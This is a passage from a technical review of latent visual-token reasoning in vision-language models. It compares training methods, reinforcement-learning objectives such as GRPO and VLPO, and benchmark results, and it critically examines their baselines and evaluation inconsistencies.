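A simpler approach is to give the latent vectors no target. Pham and Ngo (2025), in *Multimodal Chain of Continuous Thought for Latent-Space Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, built a system around a 1-billion-parameter language model. They fed its final hidden state back as input for five or ten steps and trained it with language losses only. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 56.2% without the loop to 58.9% with ten steps. Letting each hidden state attend to the image embeddings before it re-entered the model gave a slightly lower score of 58.2%. A language loss alone may make the loop slightly useful, but these results give little evidence that the vectors carry visual information.

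Li et al. use a stronger method in Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning (LIVR). They add 16 new tokens to the model's vocabulary and append them to every question. Each token starts as its own learned vector, which is the same for every image, and picks up information about the particular image as it moves through the layers. The model processes all 16 together instead of using the latent loop. In this way they resemble pause tokens, which are placeholders that have no content of their own but give a language model extra computation before it answers.

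In the first stage of training, Li et al. use a restrictive attention mask to get content into the latent tokens. The answer words can attend to the question and the latent tokens but not to the image. The question words cannot attend to the image either, because they would pass visual information on to the answer. Only the latent tokens can attend to both the question and the image. The loss is the ordinary text loss, computed only on the answer.

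On the frozen lake, a model trained this way could get the locations of the holes only from the latent tokens. If the tokens carried no information about the holes, the model would have to guess the route. The gradient therefore pushes the tokens towards whatever information improves the answer, without anyone having to specify what that information should look like. Li et al. remove the mask after four passes through the training data. Over six more passes, the model learns to combine the latent tokens with the original visual embeddings, although nothing in the loss now prevents it from ignoring the tokens again.

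They tested the design on tasks including functional correspondence, in which the model must match parts of two objects that serve the same purpose. These are the results with Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.9% |
| Latent tokens without a mask | 58.2% |
| Image given twice, no latent tokens | 58.2% |
| Mask on the answer words, no latent tokens | 59.6% |
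| Latent tokens, mask on the answer words only | 60.3% |
| Latent tokens that cannot see the question | 63.0% |
| Full LIVR | 67.8% |

Adding extra positions alone did not help. The mask also had little effect while information could still bypass it through the question words. The tokens worked best when they could attend to the question, probably because different questions about the same image require different information.

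These tests are small. The scores are consistent with a set of 146 questions, so LIVR answered 13 more correctly than ordinary fine-tuning did. On object localisation, the gain was five questions out of 122. The results across all models and tasks are more convincing, because LIVR beat ordinary fine-tuning in 25 of the 27 pairings of three models with nine tasks.

Li et al. also trained LIVR on Mirage's route-planning data without the red-arrow maps, using four latent tokens, the same number as Mirage. With the 7-billion-parameter model, LIVR scored 77.5%, compared with the 76% reported for Mirage. That is a difference of six maps out of 400, which could easily be chance, but LIVR did as well as Mirage without any helper images. With the 3-billion-parameter model, LIVR scored 66% and Mirage 46%, but Li et al. had to train that version of Mirage themselves, so the comparison depends on how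 well they reproduced it.

### Starting from reasoning steps

Ray et al. also append placeholder tokens to the question, but their method, Mull-Tokens, first trains these tokens to carry content. The warm-up stage uses solutions that contain both sentences and helper images, with a Mull-Token placed before every element. The token's hidden state has to predict the next element if it is a word, or match a single vector that summarises it, under a cosine loss, if it is an image.

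In the next stage, Ray et al. remove the text and image steps, place 20 Mull-Tokens after the question and train the model only on the answer. The tokens no longer have to resemble particular steps. The warm-up used one position for each element of the solution, whereas this stage uses 20 positions for the whole solution. A final round of reinforcement learning improves accuracy slightly.

Mull-Tokens improved scores only with a warm-up. A model trained directly on answers averaged 50.9% across four spatial benchmarks. Adding Mull-Tokens without a warm-up lowered the average to 48.5%, which agrees with LIVR's poor result for latent tokens without a mask. A warm-up on written reasoning raised the average to 51.9%, and one on both words and pictures raised it to 53.9%.

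Ray et al. conclude that the tokens need to learn from both. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the text-only warm-up left out every solution that contained a helper image, text included. It therefore had fewer examples and covered different problems. A better test would keep those solutions and delete only the images.

Training can also start from written reasoning, without helper images. In *Reasoning in the Dark*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) divide each written solution into three main steps and first train the model to write them all. They then replace the written steps with latent ones, one at a time, starting with the first, and compute the loss only on the remaining text. By the end, the model goes through three latent steps and writes only the answer.

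Each latent step in their method, IVT-LR, joins the last hidden state to $k$ visual embeddings copied from the input:

$$s_t = [\,h_{t-1};\; v_{i_1}, \dots, v_{i_k}\,].$$

IVT-LR adds up the attention that each embedding receives across all the layers and chooses the $k$ embeddings with the highest totals. On the frozen lake, for example, one step might bring back the squares around the player, and the next step might bring back the squares around the goal. The model does not have to learn to produce these vectors, because the encoder has already computed them. But like LVR's targets, they contain only information that was already in the input.

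Accuracy rose as Chen and colleagues increased $k$. At 32 embeddings per step, the three steps together covered roughly the whole image, so much of the benefit may come from seeing the image again just before the answer, and less from selecting embeddings carefully. In LIVR's control, a second copy of the image didn't help, although that test used another model and different tasks.

Chen and colleagues' ablations are hard to interpret. On M³CoT, a benchmark of multi-step questions about images, the full method scored 71.8%. It scored 46.6% without the copied embeddings, 52.2% without the hidden states, and 58.0% without either, so removing one part lowered the score more than removing both. They take the drops as evidence that both parts are necessary, but they don't say whether they retrained the model each time. If they removed a part from an already trained model, the drop may largely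 reflect unfamiliar input.

### Targets from specialist vision models

Latent tokens can also learn from models built for one kind of perception. *Chain-of-Visual-Thought* (Qin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses four such models to train about 20 tokens. Eight tokens learn from SAM, which outlines objects. Four learn from DepthAnything v2, which estimates how far away each part of a scene is, four from PIDINet, which finds edges, and four from DINOv2, which computes general-purpose features for each image patch.

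AURORA's perception tokens, from 2024, are the forerunner of this method, CoVT. AURORA trained a model to produce codes for depth maps and bounding boxes as an intermediate step. Its codes were discrete, so the model chose them from a fixed list much as it chooses words. CoVT uses continuous vectors instead and covers more kinds of perception.

During training, small decoders try to reconstruct each specialist's output with the help of the latent tokens, and the reconstruction error supplies the gradient. The depth map, for instance, is

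$$\hat D = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} \mathrm{softmax}\left(T_i F_i^{\top}\right),$$

where $T_i$ is the $i$-th depth token and $F_i$ is a set of features that DepthAnything's own encoder computed from the image. The loss measures the absolute difference between $\hat D$ and the specialist's map. An edge token works in a similar way, as a small filter on PIDINet's features, and each segmentation token prompts SAM's decoder to outline one object.

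In all three cases, the specialist's features supply most of the spatial detail, and the latent token determines how to combine them. Even when the reconstruction is good, the four vectors used for depth may therefore contain only what the decoder needs to extract a depth map from features that already encode depth, rather than the map itself. The DINO tokens have to contain more of the content themselves, because a projection layer expands them to the shape of DINOv2's features and the loss compares the two directly.

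Qin and colleagues introduce the tokens in four stages. The model learns first to understand them as input, then to generate them, then to use them in its reasoning, and finally to choose the ones it needs. At test time it can answer without running the specialists, which are needed only to turn the tokens back into pictures.

CoVT's targets are easy to produce, because the specialists can process any image and nobody has to draw anything. But the targets describe only what the image already shows. On the frozen lake, SAM might outline the holes, but none of the four specialists can draw a safe route. The targets could still help a model read the map correctly.

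### One after another or all at once

In *DeepLatent*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise the latent loop itself because it produces vectors in a single line, while an image has two dimensions. They also argue that later vectors depend mainly on earlier latent vectors, so the block drifts away from the image. DeepLatent instead builds a two-dimensional grid of latent tokens all at once.

When the model writes the start marker, DeepLatent inserts three learned vectors, and the language model computes a hidden state for each from the reasoning so far. One hidden state sets the height and width of the grid, up to 16 by 16. Another adjusts the grid's starting values $G$, and the third adjusts the features $I$ of the original image. Leaving out the random noise that Lu and colleagues add during training, the adjustments are

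$$\tilde G = \gamma_G \odot G + \beta_G, \qquad \tilde I = \gamma_I \odot I + \beta_I,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching components. Each component is simply scaled by $\gamma$ and shifted by $\beta$. A small additional transformer, the LatentFormer, then lets the cells of the grid attend to one another and to the adjusted image. The finished grid enters the language model in a single pass.

DeepLatent's training resembles Monet's but stays closer to copying. The model first learns from solutions that include helper images, and Lu and colleagues save its hidden states at the positions of those images. They then remove the images and train the LatentFormer to produce latent tokens that match the saved states. The grid takes its shape from the helper image, so DeepLatent avoids compressing the image into a few vectors. Without this matching loss, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.1% on V* and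 from 76.4% to 73.4% on HRBench4K, another test with large images.

The designs compare as follows, with Mirage included for reference:

| Design | Source of the training signal | Helper images in training? | Number of tokens | Sequential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | Averaged helper image, then the text | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Monet | Teacher that sees the helper image, plus the text | Yes | 8 to 12 in training, up to 16 in tests | Yes |
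| LIVR | Answer, with the image masked at first | No | 16 | No |
| Mull-Tokens | Words and pictures of a solution, then the answer | Yes, in the warm-up | 20 | No |
| CoVT | Outputs of four specialist models, plus the text | No | About 20 | Yes |
| IVT-LR | Remaining written steps and the answer | No, but written solutions | 3 hidden states, each with *k* copied embeddings | Yes |
| DeepLatent | Saved hidden states for the helper image, plus the text | Yes | Up to 256 | No |

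Parallel generation seems to make long latent blocks practical. When Lu and colleagues generated the tokens one after another, accuracy peaked at around 16 tokens and then fell quickly. When they generated the tokens in parallel, accuracy rose up to about 256 tokens and stayed stable at 576. Ray et al. also found that placeholders processed together did better than hidden states fed back one at a time, at every length they tried. Both results are consistent with the decline that Yang and colleagues saw when they lengthened Mirage's block.

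The loop has a theoretical advantage because each step passes through the whole language model, so the fourth vector can build on three complete rounds of computation. Tokens processed together get only one round, plus the LatentFormer's computation in DeepLatent. This should matter most for problems that people solve step by step, such as tracing a route across the lake.

Results on the lake benchmark so far show no advantage for sequential generation, since LIVR's four parallel tokens did about as well as Mirage's four sequential ones. DeepLatent, which also generates its tokens in parallel, scored higher, at 83.7%, but parallel generation may not explain its lead because it also had reinforcement learning and a far larger training set that included mazes. A fairer test would train sequential and parallel versions of one model on the same maps and check whether the sequential version improves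 relative to the parallel one as the routes get longer.

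## How does reinforcement learning handle tokens without probabilities?

Supervised training needs correct text for the model to reproduce, and often target vectors as well. Reinforcement learning needs only questions whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Mirage, LVR and Monet all add a reinforcement learning stage after fine-tuning. All three start from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which raises or lowers the probability of each word the model sampled. A latent token is a computed vector with no entry in the vocabulary, so it has no probability for GRPO to adjust.

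### How GRPO assigns credit

For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ complete responses, called rollouts. Rollout $i$ earns a reward $R_i$, which GRPO converts into an advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Suppose the model attempts one frozen lake eight times and reaches the goal twice. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failed one about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from the question. Wang and colleagues therefore train Monet only on questions that it answers correctly at least once but less than 60% of the time, which means one to four successes out of eight.

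(The Monet paper prints this formula with the group's maximum in place of its mean. That is presumably a slip, because no rollout could then have a positive advantage, and the paper's own explanation of the method relies on positive ones.)

Every sampled word receives the advantage of its rollout. GRPO then maximises the average, over all the words, of

$$\min\left(r_t\hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\right), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}.$$

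Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ is the probability that the model gave the word $y_t$ when it wrote the rollout, and $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability that the updated model gives the same word in the same context. If a successful rollout began with "right" at a probability of 0.40, and an update raises this to 0.44, the ratio $r_t$ is 1.1. The clip function keeps the ratio within a narrow range, so with $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, raising the probability above 0.48 brings no further gain. Most versions also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

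GRPO compares the rewards of different rollouts to find which choices worked better. The rollouts differ because the model samples each word at random. It doesn't sample at a latent step, so the same question and preceding text always produce the same vector. If a response opens with its latent block, all eight rollouts contain the same vectors, and comparing them cannot reveal a better one. In Monet's published examples, the model writes at least one sentence before the block, so the vectors can vary with the wording.

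### Scoring only the text

Li, Sun and colleagues compute probability ratios only for the words and leave out the latent tokens. While LVR generates a rollout, the training program records the hidden states in the latent block. When it later computes the ratios, it inserts the recorded vectors back into the same positions. The old and new models then have the same context, so any change in a word's probability comes from the model and not from different latent tokens.

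The recorded vectors are constants, so no gradient passes through them to the steps that produced them. Gradients do reach the layers that process the latent positions. Reinforcement learning can therefore train the model to use a given set of vectors better, but not to produce better ones. LVR's vectors still change during this stage, but only as a side effect, because the same parameters produce both words and vectors.

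LVR rewards the model for a correct answer and for including both markers that bound the latent block. Without the second reward, training became unstable, the model went back to answering only in text, and its performance fell. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, reward Monet for correct answers and a properly formatted final answer, but not for using latent tokens, because they expect that such a reward would make the model use them indiscriminately.

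Wang and colleagues report that Mirage also applies GRPO only to the words, and conclude that this leaves the latent part of both LVR and Mirage largely untrained. Whether this is true of Mirage depends on how the program computes the ratios. If it replays stored vectors, the gradient stops at them, as in LVR. If the current model regenerates the vectors, the gradient can pass back through them, as it does in Mirage's second stage of supervised training. It is unclear from Wang and colleagues' account which method Mirage uses.

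### Giving each vector a probability

Monet's method, visual-latent policy optimisation (VLPO), supplies the missing probability by assumption. Let $h^{\text{old}}$ be the vector recorded in the rollout, and $h^\theta$ the vector that the updated model computes in the same context. VLPO treats $h^{\text{old}}$ as if the updated model had drawn it at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) centred on $h^\theta$:

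$$\pi_\theta(h^{\text{old}}) = C\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h^{\text{old}}-h^\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

$C$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. For the old model, the curve is centred on $h^{\text{old}}$ itself, so the distance is zero and $\pi_{\text{old}}(h^{\text{old}}) = C$. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio that GRPO needs:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h^{\text{old}}-h^\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

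(The paper's printed denominator is the old model's probability for $h^\theta$, not for $h^{\text{old}}$. Taken literally, the two probabilities would cancel and the ratio would always be 1.)

Wang and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 10. If an update shifts each component of a 3,000-component vector by 0.1, the squared distance is 30 and the ratio is $e^{-30/200}$, or about 0.86. In a successful rollout, VLPO moves the new vector back towards the recorded one, which raises the ratio. In a failed rollout, it moves the new vector further away until the clip function takes effect, at a squared distance of about 45 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

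The model could have produced only one vector at each latent step, but the formula treats nearby vectors as possible too, with the same spread in every direction and at every step. The developers choose that spread. Because it is the same in every direction, the formula counts a shift in an unimportant component as heavily as an equal shift in one that decides the answer.

This matters for what VLPO can learn. The slope of the ratio with respect to the new vector is

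$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial h^\theta} = r\,\frac{h^{\text{old}}-h^\theta}{\sigma^2},$$

which is zero when the two vectors are equal. They are equal at the first update after a batch of rollouts, apart from rounding differences, because the model has not changed yet. In reinforcement learning for robots, where actions are also continuous, a system typically adds random noise to each action, and the reward then shows whether the deviation helped. VLPO records the model's own vector without noise. Its latent term therefore has an effect only after other updates, such as those from the words, have moved the vector. From then on it resists the movement in successful rollouts and amplifies it in failed ones. That is closer to a selective brake than to a search for better vectors.

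### Weighting similarity by the advantage

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, avoid inventing a probability. They built a system called MVH (Mesoscale Visual Hypotheses) as a test case for finding out what latent tokens do. Its supervised stage trains 20 latent tokens to match averages over the whole helper image and over nine regions of it, together with ten vectors built around patches relevant to the question. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the words follow the usual clipped objective and the latent tokens have their own loss:

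$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lat}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat A_i\cos(z^\theta, z^{\text{roll}})\right].$$

Here, $z^{\text{roll}}$ is the vector recorded in the rollout, $z^\theta$ is the vector the current model computes at the same position, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over rollouts and latent positions. In the lake example, the loss pulls the current vectors towards the directions recorded in the two successful rollouts with a weight of 1.73, and pushes them away from the directions recorded in the six failures with a weight of 0.58.

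A push away from one direction does not specify where to go instead. Guo and colleagues therefore add a second term, the anchor, which compares each vector with the one that the frozen fine-tuned model would compute in the same rollout:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos(z^\theta, z^{\text{SFT}})\right].$$

The full loss is the text loss plus 0.5 times the latent loss plus 0.1 times the anchor. Guo and colleagues call the anchor a trust region, but it is a penalty with no firm boundary. For a failed rollout in the lake example, the push has a weight of about 0.29, nearly three times the anchor's 0.1.

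As with VLPO, the slope of MVH's latent loss is zero until the model has changed, because a cosine is at its maximum when two vectors point the same way. Guo and colleagues make two passes over each batch of rollouts, so the model has changed by the second pass and the latent loss can affect training. They do not add noise to the vectors either.

### What replay leaves out

Xiao and colleagues, who developed ReaLVR, argue that neither stage of LVR's training directly teaches the model what the vectors it generates should contain. In the supervised stage, the vectors have visual targets, but the model receives the true vectors as input instead of its own. In reinforcement learning, the model builds on its own vectors, but these have no targets, and gradients from the policy loss (the loss based on the rewards) stop at the replayed copies. The reward also applies to a whole response, so it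 does not show which latent token helped.

In Monet's supervised stage two, the gradient of the matching loss passes only through the latent tokens. Replay does the opposite, blocking the gradient through the latent tokens and letting it pass through all other paths.

Reinforcement learning may not need probabilities for latent tokens. The model computes these tokens deterministically, so they are intermediate results, like the hidden states inside its layers, which aren't assigned probabilities either. A training program could regenerate the latent block with the current model and weight the full gradient by the advantage. This would reward the model for producing useful vectors without assuming they follow a Gaussian distribution.

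The latent losses in VLPO and MVH only push the model's latent vectors towards or away from ones it has already tried. They do not replace the gradient that replay blocks, which would show how to change each component of a vector to make a successful answer more likely.

Groups may prefer replay because regenerating the vectors requires computing them one after another and storing the intermediate results for the gradient. But ReaLVR regenerates eight latent tokens, even in its 235-billion-parameter model. It uses the regenerated vectors for an additional visual loss and the replayed vectors for the policy loss.

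### What the reinforcement-learning stage adds

The Monet and MVH papers both compare plain GRPO with their own objective, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The averages below cover the four benchmarks both papers use: V*, HRBench4K, HRBench8K and MME-RealWorld-Lite, a test on complex real-world images.

| Training | Monet, average | Monet, V* | MVH, average | MVH, V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
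| Fine-tuning only | 67.3% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| With plain GRPO | 67.0% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 80.6% |
| With a latent objective | 69.4% | 83.3% | 69.7% | 83.2% |

In both cases, plain GRPO adds little or nothing, and the latent objective adds about two points. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of latent tokens at test time. The GRPO version of Monet matched or beat the fine-tuned model when the tokens were switched off, but usually did worse when they were on. The researchers infer that GRPO improves the written reasoning and does little for the latent part.

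Their results for an ordinary fine-tuned model without latent tokens partly support this. GRPO raised that model's average by 1.2 points, whereas it slightly lowered Monet's. But it also cut the ordinary model's V* score by three points, so latent tokens cannot be the whole reason for the fall on V*.

VLPO's largest gain was on VisualPuzzles, where it raised accuracy from 30.5% to 35.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning without latent tokens or reinforcement learning scored 34.0%, so most of VLPO's gain makes up for a loss in Monet's supervised training.

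Other groups found smaller gains from VLPO. Guo and colleagues tested the released Monet models and measured a gain of 1.1 points on the four benchmarks, about half of what Wang and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues always used eight latent tokens, while Wang and colleagues chose the best of four lengths at test time. When Guo and colleagues reran VLPO on their own reinforcement-learning data, the average was almost the same. Xiao and colleagues trained Monet themselves and measured a gain of 1.4 points over five benchmarks, averaged over three random seeds.

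LVR's replay method also helps a little, even though the reward cannot reach the process that produces the vectors. Li, Sun and colleagues tested it only on their 3-billion-parameter model because they had limited computing resources. With eight latent steps, V* rose from 65.5% to 67.0%, a difference of three questions, while the score on MMVP, a test of small visual differences, fell slightly. With 16 steps, V* did not change and MMVP rose by two points. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on five larger models, the method added between 0.4 and 1.5 points on average. It added 0.7 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while ReaLVR's version, which includes the visual loss, added 4.0.

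VLPO and MVH may have improved results without reinforcement learning finding better latent vectors. Both objectives also restrain changes to the model, which could be why they avoid the drop in V* scores that plain GRPO causes. Guo and colleagues introduced the advantage-weighted loss and the anchor together, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. If GRPO with the anchor alone scored as well, the benefit would come from keeping the vectors where fine-tuning had left them.

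## Do hidden visual tokens make answers more accurate?

Models that use latent visual tokens usually score higher than the models they started from, often by four to eight points. But ordinary training on the same examples produces much of that improvement without any latent tokens. In comparisons that control for the training data, the remaining difference usually ranges from a small loss to a gain of a few points. Gains are larger on some tasks, including 11 points for Mirage in route planning with written reasoning.

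### What the benchmarks ask

Most papers in the field report scores on some of the same five multiple-choice benchmarks:

- **V\*** asks about small objects in large, crowded photographs. Some questions concern an attribute, such as an object's colour, and others concern the relative position of two objects.
- **HRBench** asks about fine details in images at 4K and 8K resolution. Half of the questions concern a single object and half require comparing several.
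- **MMVP** uses pairs of similar images that differ in some visible detail, and asks about that detail.
- **BLINK** collects short perception tasks, including counting, completing a jigsaw, comparing how much light two surfaces reflect, and reasoning across two views of a scene.
- **MME-RealWorld-Lite** is a reduced version of a benchmark on complex real-world images.

A person could answer most of these questions by searching the image, without imagining anything. A high score on V* or HRBench therefore shows that a model can find the right detail, which is useful but is weak evidence that it forms a mental picture. BLINK's jigsaws and viewpoint questions come closer to testing imagery, as does planning a route across the frozen lake.

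V* is also small, with only 191 questions. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, and at 80% accuracy the standard error is about three points.

### Mirage and the choice of baseline

At route planning, Mirage beats the same model without latent tokens, whether both write out their reasoning or give bare answers. Yang and colleagues break the results down by the size of the map:

| Map | Written reasoning | Mirage, written reasoning | Bare answers | Mirage, bare answers |
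|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 68% | 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 4 by 4 | 53% | 63% | 81% | 83% |
| 5 by 5 | 35% | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 6 by 6 | 31% | 39% | 47% | 51% |
| All | 47% | 58% | 72% | 76% |

Latent tokens improve accuracy in every row. With written reasoning, the overall gain of 11 points is too large to be chance. Without written reasoning, the scores for each map size work out to about 303 correct maps out of 400 for Mirage and 289 without latent tokens. This gain of 3.5 points has a standard error of about three points, so it could be chance, although a gain at all four sizes makes that slightly less likely.

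Models that answered directly scored higher than models that wrote out their reasoning, by 18 points with latent tokens and 25 points without them. Mirage with written reasoning beat the text-only model with written reasoning, which scored 47%, but it scored 14 points lower than the text-only model that answered directly. Reinforcement learning raised Mirage with written reasoning to 60% and the corresponding text-only model to 51%, which did not close the gap with direct answers.

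The model solved 6% of the maps before training. Fine-tuning on answers alone raised this to 72%, and adding latent tokens raised it by a few more percentage points.

Written reasoning does not always lower accuracy. On the move-prediction task, the ordinary model scored 84% with written reasoning and 83% without it, while Mirage scored 87% with it and 86% without it.

Yang and colleagues also tested MVoT, which draws the lake as it plans a route. It solved 11% of the maps. MVoT uses a different base model, so we can't infer much from its low score about whether drawing helps.

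### How much ordinary training explains

The perception benchmarks need the same kind of baseline. Guo and colleagues, who built MVH, list averages over V*, HRBench4K, HRBench8K and MME-RealWorld-Lite for several models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Model | Average | Fine-tuning data | Reinforcement-learning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.5% | None | None |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.8% | Monet's | None |
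| Ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO | 66.9% | Monet's | Probably Monet's |
| Monet, fine-tuning only | 66.5% | Monet's | None |
| Monet, full | 67.6% | Monet's | Monet's, unreleased |
| ILVR | 67.0% | Monet's | None |
| MVH, fine-tuning only | 67.8% | Monet's | None |
| MVH, full | 69.7% | Monet's | Guo and colleagues' own |

MVH gains 6.2 points over the untrained model, and Monet gains 4.1. Ordinary fine-tuning with GRPO gains 3.4 without any latent tokens, so MVH improves on it by 2.8 points and Monet by 0.7.

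The fine-tuning-only models are the easiest to compare because they all learned from the same examples. Among these models, latent tokens add between 0.7 points (Monet) and 2.0 points (MVH). MVH's gain varies by benchmark. Compared with the ordinary fine-tuned model, it answered one more V* question correctly, did slightly worse on MME-RealWorld-Lite, and scored 5.5 points higher on HRBench8K. Ordinary fine-tuning had lowered the HRBench8K score by 2.2 points, so part of MVH's gain there only makes up for that loss.

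The reinforcement-learning comparisons are less controlled. Monet's training questions are not public, so Guo and colleagues built their own set by following its recipe. Retraining Monet on that set barely changed its average score, which makes it less likely that MVH scored higher because of better questions.

The ordinary baselines also have a problem. The V* and HRBench8K scores for ordinary fine-tuning are identical to those in the Monet paper, which suggests that Guo and colleagues copied them instead of measuring them again. But they remeasured Monet and got lower scores than its developers had published. In the developers' own figures, Monet leads the ordinary model by 1.5 points after fine-tuning and by 2.5 after reinforcement learning.

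Lu and colleagues found a larger effect with DeepLatent. They trained a text-only version on the same solutions, keeping the written reasoning but removing the helper images. It scored 72.3% on HRBench4K and 50.2% on MME-RealWorld-Lite, while the version with latent tokens scored 76.4% and 52.4%. Neither version had yet undergone reinforcement learning. On MMStar, a more general test, the two versions scored almost the same.

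This is some of the best evidence in favour of latent tokens, but the training data worked against the text-only model. Lu and colleagues had discarded every question that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer without the helper images. Deleting the images from the remaining solutions leaves text that relies on a picture the model never sees. They also tried a version without the LatentFormer, the component that draws on the image to build the latent tokens. It still scored 74.8% on HRBench4K, so more than half of the advantage over text-only training did not depend on that component. (The language model could still combine the tokens with the image later on.)

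*Latent Visual Contrastive Reasoning with Multi-Branch Exploration* compares its method, LVCR, with ordinary fine-tuning at two sizes. Each LVCR latent token is a weighted average of the image's patch vectors.

| Model | V*, 3B | MMVP, 3B | V*, 7B | MMVP, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.8% | 60.0% | 78.5% | 66.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.7% | 59.0% | 79.1% | 65.7% |
| LVR | 70.7% | 60.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
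| LVCR | 75.4% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 72.3% |

At 3 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning and LVR lowered the model's V* score by the same amount, while LVCR answered three more questions correctly than the untrained model. At 7 billion parameters, the latent methods were at most two questions ahead of ordinary fine-tuning on V*, but five to seven points ahead on MMVP, a larger gain. It is unclear why they helped more on MMVP.

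### The same model, different scores

The effects in these comparisons are often smaller than the disagreements between research groups about a single model. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, give the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B a V* score of 80.6%, four points above the figure that Guo and colleagues use. These are some of the widest gaps:

| Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
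|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on V* | 76.4% (Guo and colleagues) | 80.6% (Shao and colleagues) |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HRBench8K | 63.8% (Guo and colleagues) | 68.6% (Shao and colleagues) |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on BLINK's jigsaws | 52.0% (Lu and colleagues) | 62.7% (Li, Chen and colleagues) |
| LVR, 7B, on MMVP | 63.6% (Xiao and colleagues) | 70.5% (the LVCR paper) |
| Monet on MME-RealWorld-Lite | 46.9% (Li, Chen and colleagues) | 55.5% (quoted by Lu and colleagues) |

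Two groups trained LVR separately, so its scores may differ because of the training. The untrained model is the same each time, so its scores must differ because of the evaluation. Prompts, image resolution and the way a program extracts the answer can all affect scores. The LVCR evaluation, for example, required every model to reply with only the letter of an option. PAPO, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 36% on V* there, less than half the untrained model's score.

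A latent model's score from one paper can't safely be compared with a baseline from another. Shao and colleagues measured a higher HRBench8K score for the untrained model than anyone has reported for Monet, but Monet might also score higher in their set-up.

### ReaLVR and larger models

Most of these results come from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Xiao and colleagues tested ReaLVR, which adds a visual loss during reinforcement learning, on six models from three families, the largest with 235 billion parameters. These are the average scores over MMVP, BLINK, HRBench4K, HRBench8K and MME-RealWorld, except for the largest model, which they did not test on HRBench:

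| Base model | LVR, fine-tuning only | LVR, full | ReaLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.7% | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.1% | 60.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.7% | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 53.9% | 55.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.0% | 39.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (three benchmarks) | 75.2% | – | 76.1% |

ReaLVR has the highest average in every row. Xiao and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-VL-7B experiment with three random seeds, and ReaLVR's average was 0.8 points higher than that of the next-best method, ILVR, which scored 62.9%. Both averages had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the lead is probably not due to the random seed. They also trained the latent baselines on the same data as ReaLVR. However, ILVR did better on BLINK and slightly better on HRBench8K.

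Scores also depend on how each research group trains and tests a model, which repeating an experiment with different random seeds doesn't measure. The largest part of ReaLVR's improvement over fine-tuned LVR was on MMVP, where the score rose from 63.6% to 72.0%. But the 7-billion-parameter LVR model in the LVCR paper, which had a very different training budget, scored 70.5% on MMVP. If Xiao and colleagues' version had also scored 70.5%, the gain would have been 1.5 points instead of 8.4.

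ReaLVR's advantage on Qwen3-VL-30B depends heavily on one benchmark, BLINK, where it beat the full version of LVR by 3.6 points. It won by less than a point on each of the others. But the 30B model scored 51.4% on BLINK with ReaLVR, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.9% with the same method. A larger model from the same family would normally do better, so the training or the evaluation may have suited the 30B model badly.

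Only the largest model has an untrained baseline:

| Qwen3-VL-235B | MMVP | BLINK | MME-RealWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80.0% | 73.5% | 69.8% |
| LVR, fine-tuning only | 80.9% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| ReaLVR | 81.9% | 75.4% | 71.0% |

Training raised the model's scores on all three benchmarks without damaging it, which is an achievement at this size. But the gains over the untrained model are only one to two points, and on MMVP's 300 questions a gain of 1.9 points is about six answers. There is no version trained with ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for comparison, so the extra training could account for some or all of the improvement. The other five models lack this comparison too. Xiao and colleagues show that ReaLVR is usually better than earlier latent methods, but their comparison doesn't test whether it is better than using no latent tokens.

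There is reason to doubt that hidden visual tokens make InternVL3-8B more accurate. With ReaLVR, the model scored 64.4% on HRBench4K and 55.4% on HRBench8K, while Li, Chen and colleagues report 70.8% and 62.0% for the model without ReaLVR training. The evaluations may differ, but a comparison within one paper would settle the matter.

### Describing the picture in words

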